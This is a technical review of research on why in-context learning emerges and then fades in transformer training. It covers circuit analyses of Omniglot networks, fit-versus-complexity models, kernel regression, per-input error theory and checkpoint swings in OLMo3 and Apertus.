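The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), in which Wen, Wu and colleagues tested many checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. These models were trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of data usually considered efficient for their size. Both families repeatedly lost and regained the ability to generalise from examples, even after training on trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping.

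One of their tests sets ICL against IWL. The prompt contains examples with reversed labels, such as favourable film reviews marked "Negative", and the model has to label a new review using the same reversed labels. The models switched between following the examples and giving the usual label. On long IMDB reviews, small models consistently gave the usual label, while large ones often followed the examples.

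The sharpest swing occurred in a different test, where the answers to a series of addition and subtraction problems happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the next problem broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these pattern-breaking problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. This shows that a model can suddenly change which pattern in the context it follows. It is not a switch from ICL to IWL, because a model that continues the number series is also using its context.

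Neither the training loss nor accuracy on standard benchmarks showed comparable swings. A single extra training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them, so noise from individual training steps doesn't fully explain them. ICL also didn't improve or worsen uniformly across datasets. A checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on a similar one, and results on IMDB and another set of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43.

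These swings make it risky to infer a lasting loss or gain from a few checkpoints. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, ICL declined slowly and did not return. As of late 2026, the evidence from language models shows lasting losses on unseen tokens and temporary losses on some other tasks, but no general decline in few-shot learning.

Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training affects which prevail. To test this, they continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of its pretraining data. With random data, accuracy on the arithmetic test kept swinging. With data from stretches of the original run that had favoured generalisation, the model generalised steadily, while data from stretches that had favoured the number series led it to continue the series steadily. The experiment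 covered only one test and one model, but it suggests that the choice of data can stabilise ICL late in pretraining as well as help it emerge.

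## Why in-context learning fades and what makes it last

A network that copies labels well has almost no loss left to reduce on fully bursty data, yet the Omniglot networks in the 2023 transience experiments slowly stopped copying. An explanation must also cover why a network acquires in-context learning (ICL) at all if training eventually leads to another strategy. Researchers have looked for explanations in the network's circuits, in a trade-off between fit and complexity, and in the errors of competing predictors.

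### The strategy that replaces in-context learning

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyze its internal mechanisms. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between competitors.

The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two labelled Omniglot characters, then a query from the same class as one of them. There were 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each, and labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the sequence or memorise it.

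Suppose that characters X, Y and Z have the labels 24, 25 and 31 in training, and that the query is another drawing of X. The four evaluators then look like this:

| Evaluator | Context | Right answer | What gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 | copying from the context |
| IWL | Y with 25, Z with 31 | 24 | weights only |
| CIWL | Y with 24, Z with 31 | 24 | stored associations, applied to the labels in the context |
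| Flip | X with 25, Y with 24 | 25 | copying from the context, against the stored label |

The third evaluator tests for context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid strategy that uses stored item-label associations to choose among the labels in the context. On the Flip evaluator, a network that relies on ICL scores 100% and one that relies on CIWL scores 0%, so the result shows which strategy dominates. On every test except the IWL test, Singh and colleagues compared only the scores of the two labels in the context, so chance was 50%.

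ICL accuracy rose and then fell, while CIWL accuracy climbed to 98.7%. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 and 20 million training sequences, during which the Flip score fell from its peak towards zero. Pure in-weights learning (IWL) hardly developed. Even after 16 times as much training, when the right label was missing from the context, the network picked it out of all 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% by chance.

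The network therefore still used its context after ICL had faded, but only as a list of possible labels. It no longer used the information about which label stood next to which character. This also explains why, in the 2023 experiments, in-weights accuracy rose sooner if the correct label was somewhere in the context.

### A second layer that serves both strategies

By the end of training, the second-layer heads attended from the query to the label its class had been paired with in training, regardless of which character that label now followed, and copied the label to the output. This strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), needs only one layer, and Singh and colleagues found that a one-layer network trained on the same data did learn it.

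The two-layer network nevertheless relied on its first layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowered CIWL accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the values lowered it to 59.3%. Removing its contribution to the queries lowered it only to 95.4%. An induction circuit also depends on the first layer for its keys and values, which suggested that the two strategies might share parts.

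The attention patterns supported this idea. While ICL dominated, some first-layer heads attended from each label to the character before it, as previous-token heads do. Later, the first-layer heads attended from each label to itself, so the second layer no longer received information about the preceding character. Singh and colleagues think the first layer now turned each label into something like a typical member of its class, which the query could match, but they could not verify this directly.

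Attention patterns alone can't show that this change caused the switch, so they combined weights from different stages of one run. First, they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training. Apart from the initial plateau, the checkpoints behaved as before. Those that had relied on ICL still did, even though their second layer now came from a network that used CIWL. Then they gave every checkpoint the first layer from a single point in training. Checkpoints from that point onward all used the same strategy. The switch from ICL to CIWL therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer. The induction heads in the second layer remained and became part of another circuit.

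### Why the network learns to copy first

The shared second layer helps explain why ICL appears even though training ends with CIWL. When Singh and colleagues trained the network on sequences with random labels, so that only ICL could work, the loss stayed on a plateau for a long time. ICL had emerged quickly on the ordinary data, where memorising also worked. They then repeated the random-label run with the second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of the ordinary run, and the network learned ICL quickly.

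The borrowed weights came from a network that had earlier gone through an ICL phase, so they might still have carried traces of it. To test this, the researchers trained another network on sequences that only CIWL could solve, and borrowed its second layer instead. Weights taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still allowed ICL to develop. Earlier weights did not, and neither did later ones, apparently because they had become too specialised. A network learning CIWL therefore passes through a stage when its second layer would also work for ICL.

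ICL also has to develop before CIWL is complete. When the researchers switched checkpoints from the CIWL-only run to ordinary data, ICL appeared for a while in the early checkpoints but never in the late ones. ICL was weaker with 1,600 classes than with 12,800, and it did not emerge with 1,600 classes of only five drawings each. Singh and colleagues suggest that CIWL forms too quickly in these cases, which would explain Stephanie Chan and colleagues' finding that ICL needs many classes and varied examples.

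They also ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that ICL is a necessary step towards CIWL. When they blocked ICL by preventing the first layer from attending to the previous token, the network still developed CIWL almost as usual. The other was that ICL came from lucky initial weights in particular heads. They retrained the network from the same initial weights without the three first-layer heads that ICL had used, and ICL still emerged after a slight delay, then faded a little more slowly.

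The cooperation may be limited to strategies that read labels from the context. In Musat and colleagues' two-layer network, learning concentrated on four directions in the weights. Three formed the ICL circuit, and the fourth linked each token directly to its usual partner. This stored link does not need an induction head, so learning it would not obviously help one form.

### A toy model of cooperation and competition

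Singh and colleagues condensed their explanation into a loss for four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, which extends the three-vector problem from their earlier work on clamping. It combines one error for each strategy:

$$\text{loss} = \left(E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu\right)E_{\text{CIWL}} + \kappa\,\lVert \mathbf a\rVert^2\,\lVert \mathbf d\rVert^2$$

E_ICL is the squared error of the earlier problem, in which **a**, **b** and **c** have to reproduce the product of their targets. E_CIWL is the same error with **d** in place of **a**.

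The vectors **b** and **c** stand for the shared second layer, **a** for the first layer's role in ICL, and **d** for its role in CIWL. The loss multiplies the two errors, so progress on either strategy lowers it. The last term, with strength κ, penalises having both **a** and **d**, since a first-layer head can't attend fully to the previous token and to its own position at once.

A positive μ gives CIWL its long-run advantage because perfect ICL still leaves some loss, and only perfect CIWL with **a** = 0 brings the loss to zero. In the simulations, **d** had 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which made CIWL slower to learn. ICL's error fell suddenly, then rose again as **d** slowly approached its target.

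The researchers built the toy model to reproduce transience, so the fact that it does is weak evidence for the model. But CIWL in the toy model also got briefly worse just as ICL neared completion, which they had not built in. When they went back to the transformer's loss curves, they found the same small setback.

With μ = 0, both strategies can reach zero loss, so the model learns ICL, which is faster, and keeps it. This suggests that ICL would last if changing the training data removed whatever makes it slightly worse than CIWL.

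### Making in-context learning last with exact copies

ICL is at a disadvantage probably because it has to match the query to a different drawing every time, while CIWL links the query to a label that never changes. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching character in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings across training, so memorising was as hard as before. ICL now persisted, and the Flip score converged to 100%.

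They repeated this in the 12-layer network from the 2023 experiments, with three identical copies among eight labelled characters, and ICL showed no sign of declining. But in this larger network, ICL had not completely faded by the end of training with ordinary drawings either, so the comparison is less decisive. Long flat stretches can also be misleading, because in one small network with MLPs, ICL disappeared and later returned.

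If the toy model is right, exact copies should make ICL permanent only when copying solves every training sequence. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of exact copies described above, partly tests this. In 10% of its sequences, the query's class was missing from the context, so copying failed there and memorising kept an advantage. Exact copies produced strong ICL in a three-layer network with one head per layer, but it faded as IWL improved, as the toy model would predict.

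In their 12-layer network, exact copies kept in-context learning more stable for a million steps. But at 16 sequences per step, that is only 16 million sequences, a hundredth of the 1.6 billion in the 2023 runs, so in-context learning might still have faded later.

Bratulić and colleagues, who were mainly interested in why ICL appears, argue that an exact copy makes matching almost trivial, so the previous-token head becomes useful sooner. In the three-layer network, first-layer attention from each label to the image before it developed only with exact copies.

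The method also helped a network tell from brain recordings (EEG) which movement a person was imagining. The researchers tested the network on three datasets it had not seen in training, where chance accuracy was 33%. With ordinary bursty sequences, accuracy was 33–34%. Swapping some labels raised it to 35–39%, and adding exact copies raised it to 38–48%. These scores are modest, but they suggest that the effect is not limited to images.

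Bratulić and colleagues propose that exact repetition also keeps ICL stable in language models. In 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia and two web collections, even 20-token phrases recurred more than once on average. This makes the idea plausible, but they did not train language models with and without this repetition.

Penalties on the weights can also affect how long ICL lasts. In Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer, stronger weight decay on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner. This complements the 2023 finding that ICL lasted better when the penalty applied only to the MLPs. One explanation for both results is that penalising attention weakens copying, so memorising can still reduce the loss, while penalising the MLPs hinders memorising.

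### A trade-off between fit and complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues tried to predict a network's strategy on three families of tasks without looking at its circuits. In the first, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of M urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. The second is in-context linear regression, and the third is a version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task. Each family has its own memorising and generalising predictors, and M is the number of training tasks in all three.

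Their model treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The memorising predictor's weight is σ(η), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-a}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K is each predictor's complexity, measured as the compressed size of its code and stored data. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so K_mem grows with M. The exponent a makes evidence accumulate more slowly than training steps, consistent with how a network's loss usually falls.

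Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. As long as ΔL is positive, the first term keeps growing and eventually outweighs the difference in complexity. The switch happens at η = 0, which gives

$$t^{*} = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-a)}$$

More training tasks delay the switch because they make the memorising predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in loss. The exponent amplifies both effects. For example, if a were 1/2, halving ΔL would make the wait four times as long. In the urn task, the measured time grew faster than the number of urns, although the last two points departed from the prediction as progress towards memorising slowed.

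Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three numbers a, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They repeated this for 72 combinations of network width, context length and dimension. In regression, the model explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. In classification, it matched 92% of their answers, and for the urns the rank correlation was 0.97. The close fit also held for combinations of training time and number of tasks that they had not used for fitting.

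The fit is weaker evidence about the cause. A program's compressed size may not reflect how hard the program is for a transformer to implement, and β is simply fitted to convert one into the other. The fitted β was lower for wider MLPs, which matches their stronger tendency to memorise, but the model doesn't derive this from the architecture. The model also covers only two predictors, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it only to behaviour on the training tasks.

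The formula suggests another reading of the task diversity threshold. With large pools, memorising may take longer to emerge than any practical training run lasts. In the urn task, networks moved slowly towards memorising even with many urns. On Markov chains, however, the storage limit K₂* would prevent memorising however long training lasts.

The trade-off that Carroll and colleagues proposed for regression has a similar form. After n training samples, the preference for ridge regression over memorising is approximately

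$$\log\frac{p(\text{ridge})}{p(\text{memorising})} \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n \;-\; n\,\Delta\ell$$

where Δℓ is the memorising solution's advantage in loss and Δλ its extra complexity. The complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient, works roughly like a count of the parameters that matter. To estimate it, the researchers changed the weights slightly at random and measured how much the loss rose.

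Since n grows faster than log n, the more accurate solution is always favored eventually. If Δλ is 10, for example, ridge regression is favored until about 9,100 samples when Δℓ is 0.01, and until about 117,000 when Δℓ is 0.001.

The measurements broadly agree with this. With pools of 16 to 128 tasks, networks first approached ridge regression and then turned to memorising. The memorising networks grew more complex as the pool grew, and their complexity overtook that of ridge regression at about the pool size where this pattern first appeared. Above 32 tasks, however, the measured complexity stopped rising, possibly because those networks had only approximately memorised the tasks. Carroll and colleagues offer the formula as a qualitative guide because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference.

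*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by analogy with biology, where whether fixed traits or flexible behaviour succeed depends on how reliable information is over short and long timescales.

### Fading as the end of underfitting

In regression, the generalising solution may be an unfinished version of the memorising one rather than a separate competitor. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue this in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, where they analysed kernel regression on Raventós and colleagues' task. Kernel regression combines fixed features, so it can't develop circuits.

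As the number of samples grows, this method learns the memorising predictor piece by piece, starting with the simplest polynomials. It first predicts from the average of the training tasks. Next it learns a term proportional to

$$\sum_i y_i\,(\mathbf x_i\cdot \mathbf x_{\text{query}})$$

which gives each known target y_i more influence the better its input lines up with the query. With long contexts, this approximates ridge regression and works for any task. The remaining terms capture the ways in which the training tasks, as a finite sample, depart from a normal distribution. Learning them lowers the loss on the training tasks but raises it on new ones. Generalisation then fades without any contest between circuits.

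If this is right, the shape of the task pool should matter as well as its size. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. Networks trained on an ordinary random pool approached ridge regression and then memorised. Those trained with the kurtosis reduced to 30% memorised later, and those trained with no kurtosis kept generalising until training ended.

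This is strong evidence that the number of tasks alone doesn't determine when a transformer starts to memorise. But the researchers had to construct the pools carefully, and natural tasks are unlikely to be so regular. The result is compatible with a trade-off between fit and complexity, because the later terms are more complex and fit the training data better. It is harder to extend to Omniglot, where copying already solves the whole task.

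### Choosing the predictor with the lower error

The theory in Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, works input by input. (The first author is Bryan Chan, not the Stephanie Chan who led the 2022 Omniglot experiments.) A network may use ICL for some inputs and IWL for others, depending on which makes the smaller error there. For a query x with its context x̃, the prediction is

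$$f(\tilde x) = q(\tilde x)\,g(x) + \left(1-q(\tilde x)\right)h(\tilde x)$$

The in-weights predictor g stores an answer for each item and does not use the context. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose items resemble the query. The gate q lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every input. The researchers prove that, with standard learning rules, this model ends up performing about as well as if it had used the better predictor for each input.

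After n examples of an item with C possible labels, the error of g exceeds its minimum by about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}$$

This excess shrinks towards zero, but the error of h does not, because h cannot make its weights sharp enough to remove all influence from irrelevant labels. One example has ten possible labels that are 99.9% reliable and a context of eight labels, five of them irrelevant, as in Stephanie Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences. With the constants that Bryan Chan and colleagues use for illustration, the error of h is at least 0.19. If we ignore small terms, g becomes better than h after about 120 examples of an item. With only one irrelevant label, this takes about 1,900 examples. ICL should therefore last longer for rare items and in contexts with few irrelevant labels.

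Bryan Chan and colleagues tested why in-context learning fades by training a two-layer transformer on five common and five rare classes. Each context contained one labelled item, which came from the query's class in 90% of the sequences. To estimate how well in-context learning and memorisation could each do alone, they also trained one network only on contexts that matched the query's class and another only on contexts that didn't. In-context learning faded as the memorising network caught up with the other, and it faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones. It lasted longer with 95 rare classes. With enough noise in the items, memorised labels stayed unreliable and in-context learning never faded.

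On Omniglot images with very strong noise, the transformer lost ICL as the amount of data grew, even though the in-weights network never became more accurate than the in-context one. This contradicts the theory, because a lower in-weights error can't be the whole explanation for that loss.

The theory also explains how label noise affects ICL. Suppose that each of two labels is wrong with probability p, and that the context contains one relevant example. If the errors in the context and in the answer are independent, a network that has memorised the usual label is wrong with probability p, while one that copies the label from the context is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1 that is 10% against 18%, which favours IWL. If the context and the answer always have the same error, copying is never wrong, which favours ICL. Bratulić and colleagues mostly swapped labels in this second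 way.

Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model Gemini Nano 1 to memorise which city each of eight people lived in, then gave it prompts that placed each person in a different city. The original model always repeated the city from the prompt. The fine-tuned model did so for only four of the eight people and gave the memorised city for two of the others. This fits the idea that better memory displaces in-context learning, but fine-tuning on eight sentences is very different from pretraining.

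### Fully bursty data with few classes

The accounts are easiest to compare when every sequence contains the query's class and there are few classes overall. A model can then solve the task by either copying or memorising, and memorising is easy. The predictions below follow from each account's reasoning, though the papers do not always state them for this exact case.

| Account | Few classes, different drawings | Few classes, exact copies | What decides if both strategies reach zero loss |
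|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuits | ICL brief or absent, because CIWL forms quickly | ICL lasts if it forms first | speed |
| Fit and complexity | memorising soon or from the start | the simpler strategy lasts | simplicity |
| Lower error | ICL fades once stored labels are more accurate | ICL lasts where copying is at least as accurate | left open |

Existing results fit all three accounts reasonably well. Singh and colleagues' network never acquired ICL when trained on 1,600 classes of five drawings each. In Wurgaft and colleagues' classification task, which was also fully bursty, networks memorised when there were few item-label pairs.

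By contrast, when Bryan Chan and colleagues used very few classes and always made the context relevant, ICL persisted for millions of steps on their artificial data. But the context contained only one label, which was always the right answer, so the model could copy it without matching the query to an example. On Omniglot, with two labelled characters in the context, ICL weakened after a few million steps but didn't disappear. So ICL can last with few classes if copying is easy enough.

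The accounts disagree more clearly on whether memorising can help ICL. In Bryan Chan and colleagues' model, the two predictors learn separately, so being able to memorise can only take inputs away from ICL. Singh and colleagues' random-label runs contradict this for their network, because ICL developed faster when CIWL was also possible. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula doesn't address the question, because it takes both predictors as given and doesn't model how a network builds them.

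Studies also disagree on whether a network switches away from ICL all at once or separately for different inputs. In Singh and colleagues' network, the same first-layer heads changed their behaviour for the whole task, but all classes were equally common. Bryan Chan and colleagues saw ICL fade earlier for common classes, which supports separate switching. Training Singh and colleagues' network on unequal class frequencies would show whether the same heads can attend to the previous token when the label is rare and to the label itself when it is common.

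Extending an experiment by Singh and colleagues could test whether speed or simplicity determines which strategy lasts. They took networks that had fully learned CIWL and continued training them on bursty data, and ICL did not appear. Every account predicts this result, because the data contained different drawings of each character, which made CIWL the better strategy. With exact copies instead, both strategies could reach nearly zero loss. A network should then keep whichever strategy it learned first if speed decides the outcome. If simplicity decides it, networks that started with CIWL and networks that started with ICL should eventually converge on the same strategy. Carroll and colleagues' complexity measure could identify the simpler strategy in advance.

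Testing the error account also requires measuring how accurate each strategy is by itself. Blocking attention to the previous token gives a network that can use only CIWL, and random labels give one that can use only ICL. The error account would fail if the full network still stopped using ICL on inputs where the ICL-only network made fewer errors. It failed in this way on the noisiest Omniglot images. The runs would have to be long, because a network with almost no loss left changes slowly and may appear to have settled while it is still changing.
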